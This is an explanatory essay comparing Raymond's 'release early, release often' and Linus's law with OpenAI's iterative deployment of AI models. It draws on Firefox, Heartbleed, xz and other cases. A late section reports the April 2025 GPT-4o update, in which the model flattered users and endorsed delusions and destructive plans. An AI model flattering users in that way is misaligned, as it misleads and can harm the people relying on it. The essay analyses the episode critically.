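# "Release early, release often" and iterative AI deployment

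## What Raymond's maxim says and how it is supposed to work

"Release early, release often" is the rule that software developers should give users a program while it is still rough and follow it with new versions at short intervals. The programmer Eric S. Raymond (1997) gave the rule its best-known wording, and a theory of why it should work, in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He was writing about open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on in the form of source code, the text that programmers write. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since made a similar argument for AI models under the name "iterative deployment".

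Raymond's main example was Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds began around 1991 and that several thousand part-time programmers built over the Internet. In the early days Torvalds sometimes put out more than one release, or new version, in a day. This surprised Raymond, who had worked for ten years with Unix, the older system that Linux imitates. He had believed that large programs needed a few experts who worked in isolation and showed nothing until it was ready, a style he called the cathedral. Linux was stable even though its archives took contributions from anyone and it looked to him like a "great babbling bazaar".

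The two styles rest on different beliefs about bugs, the faults in a program's code. If bugs are deep and tricky, a few dedicated people need months to remove them, so it makes sense to release every six months or less often. But if most bugs become shallow once a thousand people are testing each new version, waiting only delays the fixes. In the September 1997 text, Raymond's cathedral builders were the Free Software Foundation, which gave its source code away, so the contrast was not originally between closed and open source. He put "most of the commercial world" in that role only in later versions.

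### The maxim and Linus's law

Raymond's seventh numbered lesson, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is "Release early. Release often. And listen to your customers." His eighth lesson is the reason for it. Given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", "almost every problem will ..." (Beta-testers try out versions that may still be faulty.) He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, and shortened it to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The short version is a stronger claim because it replaces "almost every" with "all".

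In an earlier draft, Raymond wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. People who merely use a program can help to find bugs because they run into them. Understanding a bug takes somebody who knows the code, and even ten thousand more users may not include such a person.

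The maxim also bundles three claims that can come apart:

- Release before the program is polished. The usual worry is that early versions are buggy and wear out the users' patience. Raymond replied that a program can be crude, incomplete and badly documented, so long as it runs and convinces people that it could become something good.
- Release at short intervals. This concerns how fast a correction comes back to the people who are testing. A company could do it every week without showing anyone its source code.
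- Have many people look. A project could do this with one finished version a year, if enough people read the code.

Linus's law directly supports only the use of many testers, and Raymond needs further steps to get from there to frequent releases. He also later qualified "early". The rushed first version of GNOME, a desktop for Linux, suggested to him in 1999 that pressure to release too soon can cancel much of what openness gains. In a note from 2000, he suspected that he had badly underestimated the value of releasing features when they are done instead of by a deadline. So "early" is better read as describing software that is unpolished but ready to try.

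### How many testers find a bug

Raymond added most of the detailed mechanism in September 2000, after developers had read the essay and reexamined their own habits. It starts with the variety among users, who each have different machines, data and habits and so strain the program in new ways. The release log of fetchmail, an e-mail program Raymond was developing, gives an example in its *NEWS* file. He announced version 1.4 to a Linux newsgroup on 2 October 1996. By the next day the program's first real bug had turned up, and he fixed it in version 1.5 that same day. The program crashed on any message whose "From:" line began with a small "f". The bug was simple, but someone had to receive such a message to find it.

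Access to the source code also improves bug reports. Ordinary users describe what they saw on the screen, but they leave out background that the developer needs and seldom say how to reproduce the failure. A tester who reads the source can report a boundary error at a certain line, or a variable that overflows under certain conditions, and Raymond thinks a quick look at the code is then often enough to fix the problem. The gain is largest where one fault produces several symptoms, because a tester's guess about a single line may explain half a dozen complaints that had seemed unrelated.

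People can also share the work of tracing a symptom to its cause. Several paths may lead from one to the other, some short and some very long, and nobody knows beforehand which are short. A lone developer has to try them in turn, but if many people start at once, one of them will probably find an easy path. For simple bugs, skill and knowledge of the code still matter more than how many people are looking. For complex ones, Raymond expects many people to do better than a few, even when the few are better programmers on average. The debuggers report to a coordinating developer but hardly need to talk to each other, which is why Raymond restates Linus's law as "Debugging is parallelizable".

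With frequent releases, the maintainer ships a corrected version as soon as one person finds the cause of a bug, and everyone else chasing it can stop. They can also see at once whether their own symptom has gone, without anyone having to work out which fault caused it. A program that visibly improves every few days also keeps volunteers interested. Raymond thought Torvalds was maximizing the hours people spent on debugging, even at the risk of unstable code and tired users.

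A hypothetical example, not taken from Raymond, shows how much the number of testers could matter. Suppose a given bug has a 1% chance of being easy for each tester, independently of the others. The chance that it is easy for at least one of *n* testers is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 testers and about 95% for 300.

This calculation assumes that the testers find the bug independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the bug sits in a blind spot all the testers share, such as a feature none of them uses, and that otherwise each tester has a 2% chance of finding it. The average tester is as good as before. Ten testers now find the bug about 9% of the time, close to the earlier 10%. But 300 testers find it only about 50% of the time, and adding thousands more of the same kind changes almost nothing. Raymond does say that the effect depends on variation among testers,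 but he says less about what happens when a large crowd is all alike.

### Escaping Brooks's law

A reader who knew software management in 1997 would have objected that a project with as many programmers as Linux should collapse. Fred Brooks had warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The work done grows in proportion to the number of programmers, but the communication needed grows with the square of that number, because *N* people who all talk to each other have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 links between them. For 200 people, that is 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 links.

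Raymond answers that the formula assumes everybody talks to everybody, and open-source projects do not work that way. They have a core, often one to three developers who decide what goes into the program, and a halo, often hundreds of people who test it and send fixes. The halo works on separate small tasks and reports to the core. If the same 200 people have a core of 3, and each of the other 197 reports to one core member, there are 3 links within the core and 197 between the core and the halo, or 200 in all.

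That is a reduction of 99%, though some of the load has moved to the core members, who each hear from about 66 people and need time to read and judge every report. The theory therefore relies heavily on good reports, because the core would be overwhelmed if the halo sent only vague complaints.

Nikolai Bezroukov's *A second look at the Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) held that the bazaar metaphor contradicts itself. Torvalds had the final say over every change to Linux, and trusted lieutenants filtered the changes before he saw them. Bezroukov thought this looked much like a cathedral. He also thought Brooks's law could seem not to apply, but only where a working prototype already existed and somebody had solved most of the design problems, as Unix had done for Linux. Finally, he pointed out that a patch can fix a mistake in one line, but a flaw in the architecture may need a rewrite that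 no volunteer wants to take on.

Much of this is compatible with what Raymond says. He already describes a mixed model, in which a core group makes the decisions and a wider group tests, and he agrees that nobody can start a program from nothing in bazaar style. The point about architecture is more damaging, because parallel debugging helps when the faults are separable, and Raymond gives no strong reason to think that the worst ones are.

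### The fetchmail trial

Raymond tried the method himself. In June 1996 he took over a small program for collecting e-mail from a server, which he renamed fetchmail that September. By his own account, he released new versions "almost never less often than every ten days", and daily when work was intense. He added everyone who wrote to him about the program to a list of beta-testers, sent them chatty announcements, asked their opinion on design decisions and praised them when they sent fixes. The list had 287 members in November 2000. He got excellent bug reports, often with the fix attached, and the best design idea in the program came from a user, Harry Hochheiser.

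Fetchmail's log has 43 dated releases between 26 September 1996 and 18 May 1997, or one every five to six days on average. Several gaps ran to about two weeks and one to 26 days, so Raymond's "almost never" is a little generous. The log also shows problems caused by speed, such as a bug he had to repair in May 1998, three days after his own bug-fix release introduced it. He sometimes relied openly on his testers to catch his mistakes. In the notes to a 2001 fetchmail release, one of his reasons for hurrying was to learn whether he had broken two login methods while reorganizing the code.

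This is thin evidence for Raymond's theory. Nobody developed a second fetchmail in cathedral style for comparison. Raymond chose the project, led it and judged the result himself, and he admits that the program was far simpler than Linux. The size of the mailing list is only a rough measure of interest. It fell from 268 to 222 in April 1997 after new mailing-list software removed many dead addresses.

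Fetchmail, Raymond's own test case, shows the shared blind spot described in the arithmetic above. In his design notes for fetchmail (1997), Raymond wrote that the project had had "no serious or persistent bugs". But Matthias Andree, one of the later maintainers, wrote in the fetchmail (2006) design notes that they had received the program "in a pretty poor shape, security-wise". It would connect to the network with full administrator rights, and it copied data from remote machines into fixed blocks of memory without checking the length, an old and well-known way to let an attacker in. Testers had caught some faults of this sort over the years, but a security hole causes no trouble in everyday use, so hundreds of daily users can all fail to notice it.

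Raymond thought another project, EGCS, might be a better test than fetchmail, which had no rival version to compare it with. In August 1997 a group of programmers who found the GNU C compiler stagnant started EGCS from the same source code and ran it on the bazaar model. The two projects continued side by side for about twenty months. EGCS pulled ahead in features, many users found its snapshots more reliable than the official stable version, and in April 1999 the Free Software Foundation handed the official compiler over to the EGCS team. But EGCS differed from its rival both in how often it released and in who could join, so we can't tell which difference explains its success, and researchers have since had to look at many more projects.

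### What the argument needs

Some of the conditions below are Raymond's own. Others he takes for granted, because they held for the programs he knew.

1. A program that already runs. Raymond states this. Testers need something to try, and he blames the slow start of Mozilla, the open-source successor to the Netscape browser, partly on its lacking this: for over a year nobody could build it from source without a licence for a proprietary library.
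2. Self-selected and willing testers. Raymond states that contributors select themselves, and that people who care enough to study a program and repair it tend to have something useful to offer. Their consent is implicit. Everybody who ran an unstable version had chosen to.
3. Readable source. Raymond states this, and the whole account of good bug reports depends on it.
4. Fast fixes. Raymond states that quick releases spread corrections and save duplicated work. It is implicit that someone can make the correction in days, that it removes the fault, and that users will install it.
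5. A stable version for the cautious. Raymond describes this and recommends it, without calling it a requirement. Linux version numbers let users choose between the last stable kernel (the core of the system) and a development version with newer features and more bugs. Fetchmail had "gold" versions for the same purpose.
6. Failures cheap enough to survive. This is implicit. Raymond says that frequent releases leave a developer with less to lose from "an occasional botch", and for a mail program that is fair enough: something crashes, a few people grumble, and a better version arrives within the week. He does not consider a botch that does lasting harm before anyone can send out the next release.

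## Whether frequent releases and many reviewers make software better

Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, is a cleaner test of release frequency than EGCS, because Mozilla changed its release schedule while keeping much the same developers. Until March 2011 major versions came out about a year apart, and afterwards every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared 7 major and 29 minor versions from the two years around the change, using crash reports sent by users' browsers and the bug reports linked to those crashes.

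Users ran into about as many bugs as before. A version that people use for a year gets more bug reports than one they use for six weeks, so the researchers divided each version's count by the number of days until the next release. They found no significant difference in that rate or in the number of crashes per day, but they studied so few versions that they could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

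Fixes seemed to come faster. The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6, but developers fixed a smaller share of the bugs found in testing. A follow-up with newer data, *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015), found that developers were postponing harder bugs to later releases. This weakens the result on speed, because only fixed bugs have a fixing time, and postponing the hard ones lowers the median even if nobody works any faster. Across 72,114 Firefox issue reports, finished fixes also took a median of 50 days longer to get into a release under the rapid schedule than under the old one.

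Firefox crashed sooner after users started it, at a median of 360 seconds instead of 660. These figures cover only sessions that ended in a crash, so they don't show that Firefox crashed nearly twice as often. Khomh and colleagues asked six Mozilla employees about the results and got two replies. One engineer thought the drop probably came from other large changes made around the same time, and the other suspected trouble with merging many separate lines of work.

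The study tests "release often" much better than "release early". Each six-weekly version spent at least 18 weeks in three test channels, with roughly 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before release to more than 100 million. More feedback also didn't guarantee more fixes. In August 2011, about 2,600 Firefox bugs had not been touched since the release of Firefox 4 five months earlier, and Khomh and colleagues concluded that reports were arriving faster than Mozilla could sort them.

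### Release frequency in DORA's surveys

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It measures how often a team deploys new versions and what share of those deployments need immediate repair (the change fail rate). In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim recalls that the 2013 survey pointed to smaller and far more frequent deployments as the way to reliability. That makes sense, because a team that changes one thing at a time can easily tell what broke. But Kim says such teams also needed automated testing and loosely connected systems, which would prevent failures at any pace.

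The link between speed and stability is also weaker than the slogan suggests. RedMonk (2025), a firm of software industry analysts, reports that the change fail rate was consistently an outlier among DORA's measures, which led DORA to revise its method in 2024. A team with a low fail rate can also have many failures if it deploys often. A team that deploys once a month with a 20% fail rate has one failure every five months, while a team that deploys 100 times a month with a 5% fail rate has five failures every month. Frequent deployment is still the better choice if those five failures are small and easily reversed, but the fail rate doesn't measure either.

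In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 respondents, teams that used AI more released more changes but had less stable deployments. Google Cloud (2025) explains that a larger volume of changes causes instability where testing and feedback are weak. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), based on projects that use the company's build and test service, likewise found that only a small minority of teams increased their volume of changes and stayed stable. Both results concern AI use, so they are indirect evidence about release schedules, but they fit what happened at Firefox, where sorting and fixing bugs didn't speed up as much as releases did.

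### How many reviewers are enough

Robert Glass listed Linus's law among the fallacies in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He cited research on code review in which the first two to four reviewers found most of the defects that review uncovered, and additional reviewers added much less.

Some of this is arithmetic. Suppose each reviewer independently finds 40% of the bugs in a piece of code. Two reviewers then find 64% and four find 87%, so a fifth adds only about 5 percentage points. Raymond could accept this and reply that he cares about the remaining bugs, because a bug that is easy for only one person in a hundred needs a much larger crowd. Glass's evidence also comes from people reading the same code, while much of Raymond's crowd runs the program on different machines. His evidence is therefore persuasive for ordinary code review, where a project that already has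 four careful readers should probably assign the fifth to a different file, but it is less relevant to large-scale testing by users.

### Why editors are different from reviewers

Meneely and Williams (2009) weighed Linus's law against the worry about "too many cooks in the kitchen". They compared change logs for the Linux kernel in one of Red Hat's commercial systems with the kernel's known vulnerabilities, the faults that an attacker could use. Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) updated the figures with vulnerabilities discovered since. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% had a vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

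This finding is weaker evidence against Linus's law than it looks, because the heavily edited group contained only about 60 of 10,454 files and 9.5% of the vulnerable ones. Vulnerable files had also been changed more often, 14 times on average compared with 4 for the others, and frequently changed files may be larger, harder to write or more attractive to people who hunt for security faults. Still, the pattern seems to be real. In the 2010 replication by Meneely and Williams, which added the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark, files with six or more editors were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability.

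The larger problem is that the study counts people who changed the code rather than people who reviewed it. A reviewer can miss a fault but doesn't add one, whereas any edit can add one, especially if the editor doesn't know the file well. Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the changes that contributed to them, and found that a change was twice as likely to be one of these when its author was new to that code. Raymond's model already limits this danger by having a small core group decide which edits to accept. The kernel figures therefore support Brooks's worry about coordination more than they count against having many reviewers.

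Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, records who reviewed each change, which allows a more direct test. Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014) analyzed 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviewers missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Perhaps risky code attracts more reviewers. But files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had previously worked on security fixes, so the kind of reviewer seems to matter more than the number.

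Security faults also occur in different places from ordinary bugs. In a later study of Chromium, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) found only a weak link between the bugs known before a release and the vulnerabilities found after it, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. So a project can become very good at resolving its users' complaints and still be insecure, as fetchmail was.

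### Why more fixes can mean fewer bugs or more

The best-known evidence for Linus's law comes from *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020). Amit and Feitelson estimated what share of a project's commits (recorded changes to its code) were bug fixes, using a program that classifies the messages developers write with each commit. They then compared popular projects, which had at least 7,481 stars (users' marks of approval on the code-sharing site GitHub), with less popular ones from the same organization. Fixes made up 32% of commits in Google's 8 popular projects and 25% in its other 66, so the rate was 27% higher in the popular projects. Popular projects at five other organizations also had higher rates, by 12% to 44%.

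A higher fix rate, meaning the share of commits that fix bugs, could mean that developers find more of the bugs or that there are more bugs to find. Suppose a project makes 1,000 commits, contains 500 bugs and fixes half of them, one per commit. Its fix rate is 25%, and 250 bugs remain. A popular project with as many commits could reach 32% by fixing 320 of 500 bugs, which leaves 180, fewer than in the first project. It could also reach 32% by having 640 bugs and fixing half of them, which leaves 320, more than in the first project.

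Amit and Feitelson normally read a high fix rate as a sign of poor quality. They make an exception for popular projects because they doubt that Google's or Facebook's most important software falls below the company's usual standard. This assumption is reasonable, but popular projects may also be more complicated or change faster. The comparison mildly supports the claim that a crowd finds more bugs, but it doesn't show that fewer bugs are left.

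### Heartbleed

In April 2014 two groups of researchers independently reported Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL, the library that a large share of the world's web servers used to encrypt their traffic. The fault could expose passwords and encryption keys. It had been in released versions for two years, although anyone could read the source code. One other developer had reviewed the change that introduced it and missed the mistake. The project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

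Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, defended Linus's law in 2015. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes him on the recent security failures in open-source code: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking." This is a fair description of OpenSSL. Millions of people relied on the library, but very few read its code, and ordinary users had no symptoms to report. Once someone understood the fault, the fix took a few lines and came out on the day of the announcement, much as Raymond would predict.

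Heartbleed refutes the common belief that open code is safe because anyone can look at it, but not Raymond's longer wording, which requires a large base of testers and co-developers and covers only "almost every" problem. OpenSSL was popular but still lacked people with the skill, the time and a reason to read dull but important code.

### The xz backdoor

The fault in xz, a small compression package found on most Linux systems, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and added a backdoor (hidden code that gives an attacker access) to versions released in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached mainly development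 versions of Linux.

The discovery of the xz backdoor went partly as Raymond would hope. Freund, one user among many, noticed an unusual symptom and had the skill to trace it through open code, which he did about five weeks after the first bad release. Most people who had stayed on stable versions avoided the backdoor. But Freund wasn't checking xz for security, and he might not have noticed a slightly faster backdoor.

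xz also breaks two assumptions that Raymond had little reason to spell out. The core has to be honest, because it decides what everyone else receives, and here the attacker had joined it. And an ordinary bug ends up wherever a programmer slipped, while an attacker looks for the place where nobody is likely to check. Adding more testers of the usual kind helps much less when someone has designed the fault to get past them.

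### Whether Linus's law can be tested

Zemlin's defence could be used for any bug, even one that survives for twenty years, because the only test of whether there were enough eyeballs is whether someone found the fault. Read this way, the law is true by definition and gives no reason to expect a particular program to be safe.

Linus's law becomes testable once researchers define in advance who counts as an "eyeball". They could record who reviewed each file and how experienced they were, then predict that faults survive for less time in files with more such reviewers. The Chromium study comes close to this test, and its results favour a law about qualified reviewers over one about sheer numbers. The "almost every" part of the law is harder to test because undiscovered bugs can't be counted. A new kind of reviewer can help by checking code that people have already searched and showing how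 much they missed.

### AI systems as reviewers

After Heartbleed, OpenSSL gained funding and far more attention from security researchers. In January 2026 it published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE, a security company, had found with an AI system. Some were more than twenty years old. The extra money and human attention had not been enough to find these bugs, which makes it harder to blame Heartbleed on neglect alone.

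When bugs become easier to find, the people who have to judge and fix them come under more pressure. Raymond's core developers could cope with a large crowd only if its reports were good, and AI can improve reports but also makes bad ones almost effortless to send. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, saw both effects within a few months. In autumn 2025 they fixed dozens of bugs from a list that a researcher, Joshua Rogers, had compiled with AI tools. In January 2026 the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, ended its cash rewards for security reports because worthless submissions, many written by AI, were using up his small team's time.

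Formal verification can also replace some of the search for bugs. Programmers write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. This has been slow work. Verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI models that write such proofs could make the method practical for many more programs.

A proof about a program doesn't depend on how many people have reviewed the code. It can show, for example, that the program never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including inputs no tester would have tried. But it covers only the property someone chose to prove, under the stated limits, so a program free of memory errors can still contain a deliberate backdoor.

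## OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successively more capable AI systems, so that developers learn from how people use each one and society adapts to each step. OpenAI argues that this makes the arrival of powerful AI safer, which is a more ambitious claim than Raymond's argument that early releases improve a program.

Raymond's testers could read the source code, trace a fault and send in a fix, whereas people who use ChatGPT can complain about an answer but only OpenAI can change the model. Raymond wanted new versions every few days so that corrections reached testers quickly, while OpenAI's argument depends on each model being only somewhat more capable than the last. OpenAI's argument also concerns people who may never use the product, such as legislators who need time to write rules.

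In a staged release, a company releases a single system to more users or in larger versions over time, with a check between stages. It might give a new model to a hundred testers, then to a thousand customers, then to everyone. A company could practise iterative deployment without staged release by giving everyone a slightly better model each month.

Publishing a model's weights is a separate decision. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what an AI model does, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. OpenAI can withdraw a bad version of ChatGPT because it runs on computers the company controls, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI published weights in 2019, and in April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced a plan to release an open language model again (quoted in Willison, 2025).

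### Where the strategy came from

The best-documented link to "release early" is Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups. Its co-founder Paul Graham made "Release Early" the first lesson in *The Hardest Lessons for Startups to Learn* (2006). He told founders to get a first version out fast and improve it in response to users. That version could be minimal but not buggy, because users hate bugs but will put up with missing features if more are coming soon. His main reasons were that founders don't know who their users will be or what they will like, and that people work harder once a product is public.

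Graham thanked Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, for reading drafts of that essay. Altman later ran Y Combinator. During that time, David Mack, whose company Y Combinator had funded, wrote in *The Art of Shipping Early and Often* (2016) that its startups receive the advice to "ship early".

Altman has used almost the same words about AI. When asked at Stanford in 2024 whether OpenAI's finances worried him, he called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best", said it was important to "ship early and often", and immediately added that OpenAI believes in iterative deployment (transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*, 2024). In June 2026, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane also used "early and often" to describe the company's practice.

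Altman knew the startup rule and borrowed its language, but it is less clear that OpenAI's strategy came from it. In 2023 he said that OpenAI "went against all of the YC advice", partly because it took four and a half years to launch a product (Mollman, 2023, *Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke*). That remark is about the company's first years, so the advice could still have shaped what OpenAI did once it had something to sell, but Graham's essay contains no argument about safety.

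The link to Raymond is even weaker. Graham said he had been repeating his advice since 1993, four years before Raymond's essay, and OpenAI doesn't mention Raymond in its main statements of its strategy, from 2023, 2025 and 2026. The ideas may have a common origin in programmers' habits, but their resemblance isn't evidence that OpenAI took its argument from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*.

### GPT-2 and the dispute about its history

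Altman gave a different origin in *Our principles* (2026), writing that OpenAI discovered iterative deployment because it had been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a model that generates text.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It feared that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had called the original warning overblown or suspected a publicity stunt.

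In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as an example of an approach the company had given up. OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI generally smarter than humans, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, it wrote, developers could only practise for AGI by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had treated GPT-2.

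Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried that if OpenAI treats past caution as a mistake, people who raise concerns may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone delays a release.

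The dates support Brundage. OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 in nine months, each larger than the last, which is a staged release. Altman, like Brundage, says in his 2026 account that the later strategy grew out of it. Altman still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but the lack of harm doesn't show that waiting was foolish, because if a release has a 10% chance of causing serious damage, holding it back will look unnecessary nine times out of ten.

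### The argument in four premises

OpenAI's statements support this reconstruction of its case:

1. Capability grows gradually, so today's system teaches developers about the next. In 2025 OpenAI described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.
2. Real use reveals faults and misuse that testing misses. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. In 2025 it added that developers have to test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory.
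3. Developers can correct these problems before they do great harm. In 2023 OpenAI wanted a "tight feedback loop" while the stakes were fairly low, so as to avoid situations with only one chance to get it right.
4. People and institutions adapt only through exposure. In Altman's 2026 version, society has to contend with each level of capability, and this takes time.

It follows that releasing powerful AI gradually is safer than releasing it suddenly. The argument doesn't show that either approach is better than developing AI more slowly or keeping a particular model private.

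OpenAI attaches conditions to iterative deployment. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it added that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools that the model had developed instead of the model itself. It also said that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should consider how a malicious person might modify them. Altman wrote in 2026 that OpenAI also has to make its systems safe in themselves, rather than rely on iterative deployment alone. He expected periods when developers would have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

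The argument suits OpenAI's business, which needs customers. This is a good reason to check its premises carefully, but it doesn't make any of them false.

### Whether one model teaches developers about the next

The first premise makes two claims, one about progress and one about learning. Even if progress is smooth, lessons from earlier models could stop applying to later ones. OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls such insights "useful but not definitive."

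In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to the 2025 statement, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects "phase changes", in which precautions that worked for one model stop working for the next. He thought several OpenAI releases had already felt like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He worries most about future jumps, because the capability that defeats a safeguard may also make the failure more dangerous.

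His list of past jumps rests on impressions, and OpenAI can answer that it learned from all of them without a catastrophe. But smooth progress can produce abrupt results. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. The two improvements per step are about the same size, but the second turns an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. A company that had watched people use the first two models might well expect the third to be manageable.

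Mowshowitz nonetheless supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, as long as developers use it partly to learn when to stop. He also thought a company could release more boldly when it keeps the model's weights to itself, because it then has better options if something goes wrong.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a similar point in April 2023. In a passage that Willison quoted, he described the company's past approach as "infrequent major model upgrades" and suggested that developers could instead release successive snapshots from a single training run, giving the public a series of slightly better models.

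Faster progress makes it harder to keep the steps small. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of work with internal data from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

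The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability.

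METR's finding doesn't refute the first premise, because progress can speed up without becoming sudden. But faster progress does force developers to choose between larger steps and more frequent releases. If a company releases a model every six months and its progress doubles in speed, each release will contain what used to be a year of improvement. The company can restore the old step size by releasing every three months, but then it has half as long to learn from each model before the next one. Mozilla had a mild form of this problem when bug reports for Firefox came in faster than its developers could sort them.

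OpenAI anticipated some of this in 2023, when it wrote that AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. By that reasoning, METR's result is a problem for iterative deployment, which depends on having time between steps.

### The GPT-4o update

The second premise has a well-documented test. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described user reports that the model praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

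According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests of the update generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it specifically. The company launched the update on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial, despite the experts' unease.

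OpenAI took about two days after the launch to see the problem. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

A defender of iterative deployment would see this as the method working. Public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI corrected it within a week. Because the model ran on the company's own computers, users didn't have to install the fix. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

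A critic can reply that experts noticed something before the public did, and that OpenAI could have written the missing test without exposing anyone to the problem. This is a fair criticism of the launch decision, but it weakens the premise of iterative deployment less, because the experts' impressions were vague and wide use made the problem obvious.

Listening to users helped to cause the fault, which is more awkward for OpenAI. The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The small trial before launch had the same weakness, because it also measured what users liked. More users of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. It finally helped that people described the behaviour and complained about it, which is much closer to a bug report than clicking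 a button is.

Withdrawing the update also didn't cure the underlying sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix, and that fully solving it would require larger changes in how developers train their models. The episode therefore supports the claim that real use reveals faults, and it supports quickly returning to an older version. It doesn't support Raymond's expectation that once people have found a problem, the fix will be obvious to someone.

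### Whether releases leave more time to adapt

At Stanford, Altman defended the fourth premise by saying that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded. He argued that people need to use the technology to learn where it works and where it fails, and that leaders need time to react. This is plausible, since few schools would have rewritten their homework rules before the public could use chatbots.

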